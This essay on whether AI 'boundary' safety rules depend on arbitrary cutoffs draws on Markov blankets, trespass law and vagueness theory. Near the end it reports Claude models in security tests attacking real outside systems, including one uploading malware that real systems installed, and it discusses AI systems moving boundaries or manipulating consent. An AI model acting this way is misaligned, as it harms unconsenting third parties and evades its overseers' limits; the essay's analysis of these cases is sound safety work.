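Nobody has measured how the boundary between a human being and their surroundings moves when the cutoff or size penalty changes. The closest study is of boundaries inside a single brain. In *Parcels and particles*, Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021) used 360 brain scans of one person, who was mostly watching moving or stationary dots. They divided the brain into 1,024 small patches and estimated how strongly each influenced the others. They then grouped the patches into units, each with an inside and a Markov blanket, and repeated the process at successively larger scales. The 1,024 patches became 57 units, then five, then one.

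Friston and colleagues chose several of the settings. They ruled out connections longer than 32 millimeters. They also removed a pair of connections whenever the model without it was favored by odds of at least 20 to 1, which eliminated nearly 60% of the estimated connections. The blankets depend on which connections remain, so stricter or looser odds could have produced different blankets. The researchers also set the number of internal states by hand, allowing one per unit at the first grouping. The first of the 57 units had one internal state and a blanket of 73 states.

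The study measured only the brain, so it can't show whether a person's boundary lies at the skin, in the nerves or in the surrounding air. Pearson's widths don't apply to people either, because a spot has nothing at its edge to stop chemicals from diffusing, while skin blocks most chemicals and a good deal of heat. Leakage of chemicals and heat may therefore drop sharply at the skin, in which case many cutoffs would give the same boundary. But skin does not stop people from interacting or sharing resources, and Zarncke's simulated agents merged when they did either.

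Measuring a person the way Pearson measured the spots would mean recording the states of their brain, organs and surroundings together at many thousands of moments. No instrument can yet record the inside of a living person in that much detail. An unrecorded influence on both sides of the boundary could also make it appear in the wrong place.

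## Can a norm against crossing boundaries tolerate a line that could have been drawn elsewhere?

Many rules work well even though their lines could have been drawn elsewhere. In 2014 Scotland lowered the legal limit for drivers from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 milliliters of blood, while England kept 80. Human biology doesn't determine either number, yet both countries can enforce a law against drunk driving. A rule against crossing boundaries might work in the same way, even if the boundary moves as much as Pearson's measurements suggest. But an arbitrary line is a bigger problem for Critch than for a traffic authority, because he regards respect for boundaries as less arbitrary than most norms.

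### A norm that strangers could agree on

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch suggests that when living systems form colonies, standard ways of respecting boundaries tend to emerge. He labels this "speculation, but I think there's a theorem here." He reasons that very different agents are more likely to agree on a preference if they can state it in terms they all understand, such as mutual information and causation. He calls respect for boundaries a possible "Schelling" concept, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking by choosing the option that stands out.

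This is a good argument for a shared measure. Two people working independently with the same variables and probabilities will agree that one boundary leaks 0.26 bits and another 0.06, and they will rank all other candidates in the same order. But they can't determine from the ranking how much leakage to accept, and a trivial blanket ties for the top rank.

Schelling's own work suggests that zero would stand out on a scale of leakage. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he discussed the tacit agreement not to use poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" was simple, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and when. But unlike an army giving up gas, a living thing can't do without leaks, so a boundary that leaks nothing is either trivial or very large for a real organism.

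Other values stand out much less. Whether a number is round depends on the unit, since 0.1 bits is about 0.069 nats. A sharp drop in leakage would stand out more, just as a river is an obvious place for two armies to stop. Critch's claim would be strongest if leakage dropped sharply at the skin, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Critch could reply that the number can be a convention, like the side of the road people drive on. Drivers need to keep to the same side, but either side will do. This convention works because hardly anyone gains from left rather than right. But somebody usually gains from a looser or stricter boundary, and that may be an AI system far more capable than the people it has to bargain with.

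Critch cites the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of principles for research on human subjects, as an example of a written norm of this kind. He sees science as a kind of superhuman intelligence and admires how directly the report requires it to respect people's autonomy. Researchers following these principles also need a threshold. US regulations relax some requirements for studies that pose no more than "minimal risk", which they define by comparison with daily life and routine medical examinations. Review boards apply the definition to each study. This system works without a natural cutoff, but it relies on a shared idea of ordinary life and on people with the authority to decide.

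### How much do people disagree?

If every sensible method gave nearly the same boundary, the choice of method would hardly matter. Roman Leventov takes roughly this view in a comment on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. He accepts that any boundary depends on a theory, but thinks the difference between the boundaries that theories identify is "usually negligible".

That is plausible for telling a person from a chair. But Leventov is comparing theories, and even within a single theory, changing the cutoff tripled the width of the band around Pearson's spots. He also asks whether an animal's consciousness is located in its brain, in its whole body or partly beyond the body, and theories differ a great deal on this. A rule that protected only the brain would allow someone to break the animal's leg.

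In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, miyazono argued that people must choose some boundaries by preference, such as property lines and the powers of towns, which vary with culture and law. miyazono saw an advantage in this, because engineers could build AI systems to match the boundaries that the law already protects, not only those that someone can derive objectively.

miyazono guessed that boundaries which emerge without anyone choosing them might be enough for preserving life. But the comment's own hard cases include some about life and death, such as when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary and whether euthanasia always violates one. The question of how much of a toxin someone may feed you belongs here too. A breath of carbon dioxide is harmless and a large enough dose of alcohol is fatal, so preferences can't be confined to questions of property.

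A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* wanted to start by asking which boundaries would be effective, given the situation and the goal. They gave the example of two people locked in a tiny closet, who may be unable to keep any personal space but still need to get along. They also asked at what age a child has full boundaries, and how a dying person's boundaries fade. Another reader objected that boundaries aren't things people "set" or "establish". On that view, the closet changes a custom about personal space but not the boundary formed by each person's skin.

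The objection works for the closet but not for the child, whose independence grows over many years. But asking what is effective requires someone to supply the goal, and Critch and Lakin turned to boundaries partly to avoid relying on people's goals and preferences.

### One agent with several boundaries

Philosophers have had a similar argument about organisms. Bruineberg and colleagues objected that a Markov blanket identifies an agent's boundary only given further assumptions, including the choice of a model. Mark Sprevak (2022), in *What realism about agents requires*, replied that such assumptions are necessary and need not be arbitrary. Cells, people and nations can all count as agents, and their boundaries overlap, so you have to say which kind of agent you mean before asking where it ends. To find blankets in a simulation, Friston had to decide how strong an interaction between two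 particles must be to count as a connection, and Sprevak treats even this threshold as part of specifying which kind of agent is meant.

Andy Clark, another philosopher, had argued in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017) that a living agent's boundary is neither unique nor stationary. Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado go further in *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022). They argue that agents must form their own picture of where they end to work out what their actions cause, and suggest that this puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

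Sprevak's reply explains why a cell biologist and a diplomat use different boundaries. It doesn't settle a dispute between two engineers who agree that the subject is a living human body, use the same variables and differ only over whether the cutoff should be 0.1 or 0.05 bits. In their response to the commentaries, Bruineberg and colleagues say that treating blankets as real boundaries requires at least a "stable and non-arbitrary mapping" between the model and the system. They think such a mapping is unlikely outside toy models.

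A scientist can use several boundaries, each for a different investigation, but an AI system deciding whether to act needs a single verdict. If AI systems had to respect every boundary that anyone could draw, one assisting a surgeon could not cut through a single cell. If respecting any one boundary were enough, a system could pick whichever one allowed its plan.

### Exhaust in a neighbor's lungs

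Moral philosophers know this problem from the theory of self-ownership, which holds that people own their bodies much as they own property. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick describes a person's rights as a line around an area of "moral space" and asks whether others may cross it if they pay compensation. He sees two problems with allowing this in general. People would fear assault even if they knew they would be compensated. And if the payment only covered the loss, whoever crossed the line would keep the whole gain from an exchange the two should have negotiated.

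Forbidding every crossing is no easier, because almost anything people do puts others at some risk. Nozick notes that the natural-rights tradition treats stealing even a penny or a pin as a violation, so it sets no minimum size for harms that are certain. He could not see a principled way to decide, within that tradition, which probabilities of harm are too high. Multiplying the harm by its probability does not help, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10,000 is then equivalent to losing one cent, and taking a cent is already a violation.

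Pollution shows the difficulty clearly. Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that natural rights to property, usually associated with leaving businesses alone, look very different when applied to pollution. In an everyday case from Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016), someone backs a car out of the driveway, and a few particles of exhaust settle in a neighbor's lungs. If the neighbor owns those lungs and refuses any payment, a strict rule forbids the drive.

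The philosopher David Sobel has developed this objection furthest. In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, he examines the most sophisticated attempts to rescue libertarian self-ownership and finds them all seriously flawed. In *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, he points out that a strict rule threatens to forbid every fire unless everyone the smoke might affect agrees to it. He thinks the mistake is protecting people equally strongly against every infringement, however small.

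Ownership can't justify the obvious remedy, a threshold below which particles don't count, because you own each cell of your lungs as fully as the rest. The justification has to come from something else, such as the harm the particles do or the value of driving. Nozick concluded that a society should presumably permit polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs. According to an article from the Mises Institute, the political theorist Nicola Mulkeen objects to this kind of reasoning because if valuable activities can outweigh small crossings, rights start to look less important than social benefit. A second post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians similarly concludes from Sobel's work that weakening self-ownership makes it more plausible but less attractive as a foundation for a morality that doesn't simply add up consequences.

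Boundary rules for AI involve the same choice, with bits in place of particles. Even a lamp's heat can count as infiltration, so the limit has to be above zero, but Critch's formula does not determine how high it should be. Good reasons for a particular limit will refer to health, comfort or the usefulness of electric light. Compensation also depends on such considerations, since the system would have to know how much each crossing harms the person.

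A threshold can still be justified. davidad can accept one because he expects people to write other goals into the specification anyway. A threshold is more awkward for Lakin, who hoped to define safety without first learning what people prefer.

### How courts have drawn the line

Courts have had to decide such cases without first having a theory. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the US Supreme Court considered how far upward a landowner's property extends. Thomas Lee Causby kept chickens near an airfield in North Carolina, and military aircraft passed as low as 83 feet above his land. About 150 frightened chickens died by flying into walls, and he had to give up his chicken business.

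An old legal maxim held that a landowner's property extends all the way to the sky. This line is sharp, but it would make every flight over private land a trespass. In United States v. Causby, the Supreme Court said the doctrine had no place in the modern world. It held that landowners control at least as much of the airspace as they can occupy or use in connection with the land, and that flights become a taking of property when they are low and frequent enough to interfere directly with the land's use. The Court declined to say exactly where that happens. It ruled for Causby on the principle and sent the case back for more precise findings about the flights.

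In *Martin v. Reynolds Metals* (1959), fluorides from an aluminum plant had settled on an Oregon ranch and made the land unfit for cattle. Oregon's Supreme Court held that invisible particles entering land can be a trespass, and that in principle energy can be too. The classification mattered because the owners had six years to sue for trespass but only two for nuisance, the usual claim against a polluter. But the court accepted that some intrusions are too trifling to count. In 1948, it had refused to treat light from a racetrack as a trespass on a drive-in movie theater.

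Alabama's Supreme Court stated a threshold more openly in *Borland v. Sanders Lead* (1979), a case about lead from a plant that recycled car batteries. Someone who walks onto your land without permission commits a trespass even if they do no damage, but the court required substantial damage for particles that drift in. In 1999, a Michigan appeals court rejected this approach and limited trespass to tangible objects, leaving dust and noise to nuisance law.

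Two states can therefore draw the line in different places and both have workable laws. In Alabama, a person who walks onto someone's land without permission is trespassing whether or not they do harm, while particles count as trespass only if they cause harm. The Michigan court does not count dust as trespass, but a landowner whose property it has ruined can still sue for nuisance. An AI system that follows only a boundary rule has no second rule to cover the harms that the boundary rule misses.

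### Vague lines and movable ones

When a boundary depends on a cutoff, each cutoff gives an exact line, and the uncertainty is over which cutoff to use. This differs somewhat from the vagueness of "tall" or "bald", but theories of vagueness still help, because several of them treat a vague word as a choice among exact lines.

Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, most directly accommodates a line that could have been drawn elsewhere. It holds that a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. On this view, an act definitely crosses a boundary if it does so at every reasonable cutoff. Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) defends the rival view that a vague word has one exact limit that nobody can know. If that were true of personal boundaries, an engineer would still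 have to pick a number without knowing the right one. A third family of theories allows truth to come in degrees, as infiltration already does, but an AI system must eventually either act or not act.

Fine's approach is the most useful here because it separates the cases that depend on the cutoff from those that don't. It doesn't specify which cutoffs are reasonable, and "reasonable" is also vague. Still, people may agree that 0.00001 bits is too strict and 10 bits too loose without agreeing on any value in between.

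### When a movable line does little damage

Suppose people can't decide between two reasonable settings. The damage from choosing the wrong one is roughly

D = Σ n(a) · c(a)

The sum D covers only acts that are violations at one setting and not at the other. n(a) is the number of times act a happens, and c(a) is the cost of a wrong verdict on it. If the choice of setting reverses the verdict on a million puffs of exhaust, and each wrong verdict costs a hundredth of a cent, D is $100. If it also reverses the verdict on one poisoning, the poisoning accounts for almost all of D.

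D therefore stays small when serious cases fall on the same side of the line at every reasonable setting. The formula also assumes that everyone knows in advance which setting applies, that marginal cases are easy to settle, and that nobody with an interest in the outcome can move the line. If these assumptions are also roughly true, a movable line does little damage.

Drunk-driving laws nearly meet all four conditions. Scotland and England set different limits, but a driver with 200 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood is over both, and a sober driver is under both. The limit is published, a breath test settles most cases within minutes, and no driver can change the limit.

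### Do grave cases change sides?

Moving the cutoff in a boundary definition can change whether a rule forbids a lethal act. In the pacemaker example, a rule against infiltration forbids the lethal radio command until a stricter cutoff reclassifies it as perception, which the rule permits. Under a no-touch rule limited to direct contact, the same change turns the command from permitted into a violation.

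Bits don't measure how serious an act is. Whether the fourth of the five switches belongs in the boundary may make little difference in bits, but that switch could control a porch light or a ventilator.

Some attacks get the same verdict wherever the cutoff is set. Stabbing someone, for example, always violates a no-touch rule if people decide in advance that the organs are part of the inside. But stability isn't enough, because the verdict on a grave case can be the same at every cutoff and still be wrong. A no-touch rule limited to direct contact would probably permit blocking out the sun at any reasonable cutoff.

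davidad's definition copes better with secret poisoning, which it counts as a large violation. It copes less well with a superhuman persuader, where the harm could be grave and the verdict is unclear. Neyman's night watchman has no difficulty with most borders, since moving a line by a few meters does not change whether an armored division has invaded. Taiwan is different because the dispute is over the whole island, and one answer permits a war that the other forbids.

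### Is the line public and fixed in advance?

The night watchman best meets this condition, since the powers would sign an agreement before anyone built the system. davidad's original plan could also do well if the people who approve the world model published the boundaries in it. Critch's and Lakin's proposals would need more than a published cutoff. You can't tell from a cutoff of 0.05 bits whether your hearing aid or your front door is inside your boundary. That also depends on the variables, the time step and the probabilities, so the line may move even if the cutoff stays the same.

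Pilots can more easily tell whether they have crossed a boundary. When the Supreme Court decided *Causby*, federal rules set minimum altitudes for airliners of 500 feet by day and 1,000 feet at night, and pilots could check their height with an altimeter.

People also need to know what others take the line to be. The blogger tsvibt (2025) argues in *Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries* that it is much harder to reach common knowledge about an idea when you can't easily tell what other people think of it. In tsvibt's example, people's answers to different questions about embryos are partly independent, so no single yes-or-no question sums up their opinions well enough to coordinate around. This problem would be extreme for a boundary made of thousands of measured variables. Human norms about bodies may use simple lines, such as "don't touch people without asking", because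 these avoid the problem.

### Are marginal cases cheap to settle?

Between people, marginal crossings are often tolerable. When the electrician in Critch's example joins your conversation, you can laugh or ask them to stop, and little is lost either way. This depends on whether both sides can talk about it afterward and whether the crossing can be reversed. An AI system dealing with millions of people might meet many marginal cases before anyone complained about the first, and small influences can add up to a large one.

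Nobody can yet measure how much information leaks across a person's boundary, so measurement won't settle these cases soon. A court can hear witnesses about physical harm, such as dead chickens, but a judge would have little evidence for deciding whether an act leaked 0.04 or 0.06 bits.

davidad's plan has an advantage because the formal checker would reject a policy before anyone deployed it. If another policy would do nearly as well, rejecting a doubtful one costs little. If the doubtful policy is the only one that would stop a pandemic, settling the marginal case could be very expensive. Neyman's panel of people or AI systems could decide small border incidents cheaply, provided it worked faster than the armies involved.

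### Can an interested party move the line?

In *Causby*, the government's lawyers argued that its aviation agency had approved the glide path its planes were using, so the flights were in public airspace. The Court disagreed, since a path for landing isn't the same as a minimum safe altitude for flight. It added that if the agency had set the minimum at 83 feet, whether that regulation was valid would have been a separate question. A court that is independent of the agency can stop the government from moving the line in its own favor.

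Boundary rules for AI are weakest on this condition. If people redraw a boundary from fresh measurements, an AI system can move it without breaking the rule, by making the surroundings quieter or noisier. This would be like letting drivers change the legal alcohol limit by drinking more. Fixing the boundary in a world model before the search for a policy begins would help, though in davidad's plan AI tools help build the model. It would help less if the model calculated the boundary from the current state of the world, because a policy could still change the result.

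The developer also has an interest in where the cutoff is set. Under a no-touch rule, a company gives its product more freedom by loosening the cutoff, which outsiders would probably notice and criticize. Under an infiltration rule, it does so by tightening the cutoff. In the five-switch example, going from 0.5 to 0.05 bits raises the number of switches the system may use from two to four, and the company could truthfully announce that it now tolerated only a tenth as much leakage.

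Every party to the night-watchman agreement would also have a stake in where the borders lie, but their interests conflict, so none could easily move a border alone once all had signed. The panel that resolves ambiguities would be easier to capture. If it consisted of AI systems that the night watchman could influence, the night watchman could help determine the borders it enforces.

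## Which repairs reduce the dependence on a setting?

If a boundary rule depended less on its cutoff, people would have less to argue about, and a developer or an AI system would gain less by changing the cutoff. Zarncke's idea of choosing ε by how well it helps predict an agent gives a reason to prefer one value, but the rule still depends on that value. Other repairs are meant to make the rule less sensitive to the value or remove the need for one.

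### Making the rule hold across a range

People could agree on a range of cutoffs rather than a single one, and let an AI system act only if the rule permits the act at every cutoff in that range.

Suppose the cutoff for the five switches can range from 0.05 to 0.5 bits. The boundary contains the first four switches at 0.05 and the first two at 0.5. A no-touch rule that has to hold across the range puts switches 1 to 4 off limits, which is the same result as using 0.05 alone. An infiltration rule that has to hold across the range forbids using switches 3 to 5, as it would at 0.5 alone. Each rule therefore depends on only one end of the range, and people who disagreed about the cutoff can now disagree about where to set that end.

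They could avoid the argument by choosing endpoints that nobody would defend as cutoffs, such as 0.00001 bits and 10 bits. But both rules would then forbid the AI system from setting any of the five switches. If the switches include a person's eyes and ears, the system could not show or tell that person anything.

A rule that has to hold at several settings can protect a larger region than it would at any single setting. In the earlier example of a display that shows how two switches are set, a loose cutoff selected the display and a strict one selected the switches. A no-touch rule that has to hold at both cutoffs protects the display and both switches.

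A milder version would forbid only what is a violation at every cutoff in the range, and would ask a person about cases where the answer depends on the cutoff. With a range of 0.05 to 0.5 bits, those cases are switches 3 and 4 under either rule. But a question reaches the person through their eyes or ears, so a no-touch rule would need an exception for asking. A system that affects millions of people might also have to ask very often.

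A range also doesn't correct a mistake common to every cutoff in it. If switch 1 is the radio link to someone's pacemaker, the infiltration rule lets the AI system use it at every cutoff from 0.05 to 0.5 bits. The rule would forbid this only if the range extended to 1.66 bits, and it would then forbid every other switch too.

### Charging for influence

With a cutoff, a tiny difference in leakage can decide whether an action is allowed or forbidden. A graded penalty that rises with the AI system's influence would remove this abrupt change.

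One continuous measure is Possati's Markov blanket density, from *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*. If X is the inside, Y the outside and Z the boundary between them, the density is

ρ = 1 − I(X; Y | Z) / I(X; Y)

The density is 1 if knowing the boundary removes all the information that the inside and outside share, and 0 if it removes none. Possati developed this measure to describe how agents move through their surroundings, not as a safety rule.

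The density works badly for the five switches. Suppose the boundary contains the first three. The other two share 0.06 bits with the registers whether or not an observer knows the first three, so the density is 0. It is also 0 for every other boundary that leaves a switch outside. When the boundary contains all five, nothing remains outside and the formula becomes 0/0. Possati's procedure adds a tiny number to the denominator and caps the result, which gives 0.999. Adding the last switch therefore still causes a sudden jump, from 0 to 0.999, because the density measures how well a boundary screens off what lies beyond it, and these switches are separate channels that screen off nothing.

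The measure can also hide how bad a boundary is. In Pearson's chemical spots, conditioning on the flow across the edge raised the shared information from 0.075 to 0.130 nats, which gives a density of about −0.73. Possati recognizes that the density can be negative and replaces any negative value with 0.001. A boundary therefore scores about the same whether conditioning on it greatly increases the shared information or leaves it unchanged.

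Someone must also choose a boundary before calculating its density. Possati's procedure replaces the choice of a cutoff with the choice of two radii around a point. Everything within the smaller radius is the inside, and everything between the two radii is the blanket. The simulations used radii of 0.1 and 0.2.

A simpler scheme would penalize the AI system for influence directly, without drawing a boundary. At 10 points per bit, the penalty would be 9 points for setting switch 1, half a point for switch 4 and a tenth of a point for switch 5. Raising the rate by 10% would raise every penalty by 10%, so a small change in the rate would change the penalties only slightly.

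But the system would then act whenever the benefit exceeded the penalty, so a large enough benefit would justify anything. The undetectable poison from the second section would also receive a smaller penalty (0.11 points) than the lamp that warms a sleeper (0.3). Raising the penalty rate would not change that order, because both penalties would rise in proportion.

Critch thinks it is a mistake to combine an AI system's goal and the scope of its job into one quantity to maximize. In the discussion under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Leventov argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical by most standards. Lakin wondered whether the theory might then have to "minimize net boundary violations", but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism. Adding a hard limit on violations to the penalty for them would restore the prohibition, but somebody would have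 to choose the limit.

### Weighing many boundaries together

A commenter on one of Lakin's posts wanted to count many boundaries at once. The commenter argued that two friends who work well together form something with its own membrane, and so do a family, a company and a neighborhood. The commenter expected to need "an integral over possible membranes", a weighted total across all of them, and thought individual people should get most of the weight, ideally without anyone having to specify that by hand.

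The same method could combine different cutoffs. Let w(b) be the weight of boundary b, with all the weights adding up to 1. The protection a variable receives is the total weight of the boundaries that contain it:

protection(v) = Σ w(b), summed over every boundary b that contains v

Two people trying to weight the cutoffs neutrally might choose different weightings. One might give equal weight to every cutoff between 0 and 1 bit. The other might give equal weight to each tenfold range between 0.001 and 1 bit, so cutoffs from 0.001 to 0.01 together count as much as those from 0.1 to 1.

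| Switch | Protection with equal weight per bit | Protection with equal weight per tenfold range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 | 26% | 80% |
| 4 | 6% | 59% |
| 5 | 1% | 33% |

Protection now declines gradually from one switch to the next, but the fourth switch gets almost none under one weighting and more than half under the other. The result depends on the choice of weights instead of the choice of cutoff. If an AI system needs a yes or no, someone must also decide how much protection counts as a yes.

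Weighting different kinds of boundary is harder still. A human body contains about 30 trillion cells, each with a membrane, so equal weights would make the person count for almost nothing compared with their own cells. Lakin had already pointed out in the post that people don't value many of the possible membranes, and asked why the important ones shouldn't be specified explicitly. The commenter agreed that this might work as a backstop, but asked what would happen to dogs, or to people outside the protected group, such as those outside a particular state.

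Boundaries can also conflict. Someone who leaves a friendship may protect themselves but end the friendship, which has a boundary of its own. Leventov thinks good behavior requires resolving conflicts among infinitely many ways of dividing the world, and doubts that a single rule could do it.

### Finding boundaries by experiment

Critch's infiltration depends on φ, the probabilities of different histories of the world, as well as on any cutoff. One reader argued that this leaves Critch's definition incomplete, using the example of Lenia, a computer simulation in which smooth patterns glide about and keep their shape. If φ includes only one pattern crossing an empty world, many arbitrary divisions of that world probably have low infiltration, because so little happens there. Adding histories in which the pattern dodges bullets or meets other patterns would rule out these divisions, but somebody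 has to decide which histories to add and how likely to make them.

The reader proposed deriving φ from the stable mechanisms of the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions. Researchers could then look for boundaries by intervening, which means changing one thing and seeing what else changes.

Intervention solves the earlier problem of control that carries no information, because an experimenter can turn off a switch that an AI system always keeps on. Removing the cutoff is harder. If any influence counts, all five switches belong in the boundary. If only detectable influences count, the number of trials acts as a cutoff. An experimenter would need 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the fourth register copy its switch at least once, and 299 for the fifth.

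*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) shows the same difference between a definition and a method. It concerns AI agents that learn by trial and error and need to know which of their measurements they can affect. Under its definition, a measurement is within an agent's sphere of influence if any causal path leads to it from one of the agent's actions, however small the effect. The method assumes that the effect is large enough for a chosen statistic to detect, that experimenters can override the agent's actions, and that the causal relationships stay the same during testing. The last two conditions are easy to arrange in a simulation. To apply the method to a person, experimenters would have to override the person's actions, which is the kind of interference that boundary rules are meant to prevent.

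An experiment can measure what crosses a boundary without determining where the boundary should be. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats the boundary, the scale of observation and the time horizon as choices made by the experimenter.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use interventions to identify which parts of a system are agents. They define agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If experimenters move the cheese to the left and let the mouse learn this, it starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. Pearson's empty patches of chemicals would presumably fail this test too,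 although they had better boundaries than the spots.

But the result depends on which variables the researcher includes. If a model includes the mouse's position but leaves out its decision, the method labels the position as the decision. Kenton and colleagues add that the model's level of detail may affect whether the method finds any agents. Under their definition, a thermostat on its own isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have designed it differently for such a heater.

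When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues recognize this as an error and hope to correct it. The error matters for AI safety because, until someone corrects it, the method could treat an assistant that fully shares its user's goal as part of the user, as Zarncke's program might.

### Counting every difference that matters

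*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) avoids a leakage cutoff by returning to exact definitions. It starts with a system already divided into two parts, such as an agent and its environment. It then groups together all histories of the environment that lead to the same predictions about the agent's next step, given the agent's own past. These groups form the simplest summary of the environment that keeps everything needed for those predictions, and this summary serves as the agent's sensory boundary. The same procedure in the other direction gives the active boundary.

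Rosas and colleagues proved that every such system has exactly one causal blanket, apart from differences in labeling. Because the definition uses whole histories, it also allows an agent to have memories that its present senses don't reveal.

If the registers are the agent and the switches are the environment, the sensory boundary consists of all five switches. It would exclude a sixth switch connected to nothing, but it includes the fifth as fully as the first because even a 1% influence changes the prediction. For a person, the boundary would have to include every virus and every trace of heat that affected what happened next.

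The method also can't determine where the agent ends, because the researcher has to specify this. If the researcher counts the first register as part of the environment, the first switch is no longer part of the boundary.

Sometimes the blanket doesn't account for everything the two sides share. If X is the agent and Y the environment, the missing part is

I(Xₜ₊₁; Yₜ₊₁ | the pasts of X and Y)

The next states of the two parts can share information that neither part's past explains. This may happen because the measurements are too infrequent or because the two parts work as a whole. Rosas and colleagues suggest using the amount of this information to judge how well a system can be described as an agent that perceives and acts. A rule that used this measure to decide whom to protect would need a threshold.

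### Letting the person decide

A surgeon who cuts a patient's skin crosses a boundary at any cutoff setting. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad pointed out that without a protocol for opening boundaries, an overzealous protector could stop the surgeon, and the patient could do nothing about it.

Critch's example of two paramecia exchanging DNA suggests how a protocol might work. The exchange is acceptable because of how it came about, so the exact location of each membrane matters less. Similarly, if you agree to let an AI assistant adjust your hearing aid, nobody needs to calculate whether the hearing aid is inside your boundary at a setting of 0.05 bits.

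An AI system that relies on consent still needs a rule for when to ask for it. If it had to ask about every influence, it would need permission from everyone who could see a light before switching it on. Asking only about influences above some size would bring back a cutoff, which would now determine when the system has to ask. Infants and unconscious patients can't answer, so someone must also decide who speaks for them.

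An AI system could also influence the answer. Another commenter described membranes as filters and warned that an agent could be manipulated into letting in something harmful. Preventing this requires a limit on how far the system may shape the person's decision, and that limit is itself a kind of boundary around the person's thinking. Critch's description error can't be used to set that limit, because it doesn't distinguish a considered choice from one that a persuasive AI system prompted.

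Lakin notes in the compilation that consent does not always cancel a violation, and suggests that breaking a promise can be a violation. If Alice promises Bob something, he plans around it, so she takes something from him if she breaks the promise. On that view, an AI system that agreed to run the economy and then stopped would have violated people's boundaries, because those boundaries would include agreements. Agreements are much harder to locate than a physical boundary such as skin.

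davidad wrote that Critch's full vision of boundary protocols would be "strictly superior" to his own if it worked. But he could not see how to fill in the mathematical details.

### Using lines that people have declared

Property law and computer permissions don't depend on measuring bits. Lakin's compilation includes work on the object-capability model by Mark Miller, a computer-security researcher at the Foresight Institute. Under this model, a program can read or change something only if it holds permission, and cryptography can enforce the permissions. Lakin similarly describes people's boundaries as things that only they can observe and things that only they can control.

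In the five-switch example, a person might allow an AI system to set only switches 2 and 3. Like the earlier fixed list of senses, this list would not change with the strength of the switches or the noise around them.

The list protects only what its writer thought to include. People with little power may also have little say in where the boundaries are set.

A declared line can also fail if an AI system misjudges which side of it something is on. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models, during security tests, broke into real outside systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. The models' instructions described a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. No leakage cutoff was involved, but the instructions also did not list which systems the exercise covered.

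In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning, but treated the company as part of the exercise because the company's systems were reachable and it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with hints that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead significantly less often, so a clearer boundary would probably have helped.

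It would have helped less with Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while uploading malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed the software. In reruns, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found that the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing the task and that the model was reckless about possible harm.

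Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An enforced permission does not rely on the AI system to judge where the boundary is. But engineers can enforce permissions much more easily on a computer network than around a person's body or thoughts.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Effect on the cutoff | What someone still has to choose | Main cost |
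|---|---|---|---|
| Range of cutoffs | Harmless where verdicts agree | The ends of the range | A wide range can forbid ordinary contact |
| Graded cost | Moved into a price | The price of influence | A large benefit can justify any crossing |
| Weighted boundaries | Moved into the weights | How much each boundary counts | Moral judgments become numerical weights |
| Experiments | Moved into the test | The variables, level of detail and number of trials | Researchers have to interfere with the person |
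| Causal blankets | Removed | Where to divide agent from environment | Even the faintest influence counts |
| Consent | Harmless where people can decide freely | When to ask, and what counts as a free decision | Manipulation, and missing mathematics |
| Declared lines | Removed | The lines themselves | Gaps, and mistakes about which side something is on |

Causal blankets remove the cutoff, but a person's boundary would then have to include too much of the world to be useful for most safety rules. Declared lines are more practical, and they do best on the last of the four conditions for tolerating a movable line, that no interested party can move it. This requires giving up the hope that an outsider could find the boundary without being told.

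A safety proposal could combine a range of cutoffs with consent. Testing the range would identify the cases in which the choice of cutoff matters, and the person affected could settle many of them by giving or refusing consent. This would work best for small, reversible acts by a system that has no stake in the answer. It would be much less reliable for a superhuman persuader, which could obtain consent through the same persuasion that makes it dangerous.
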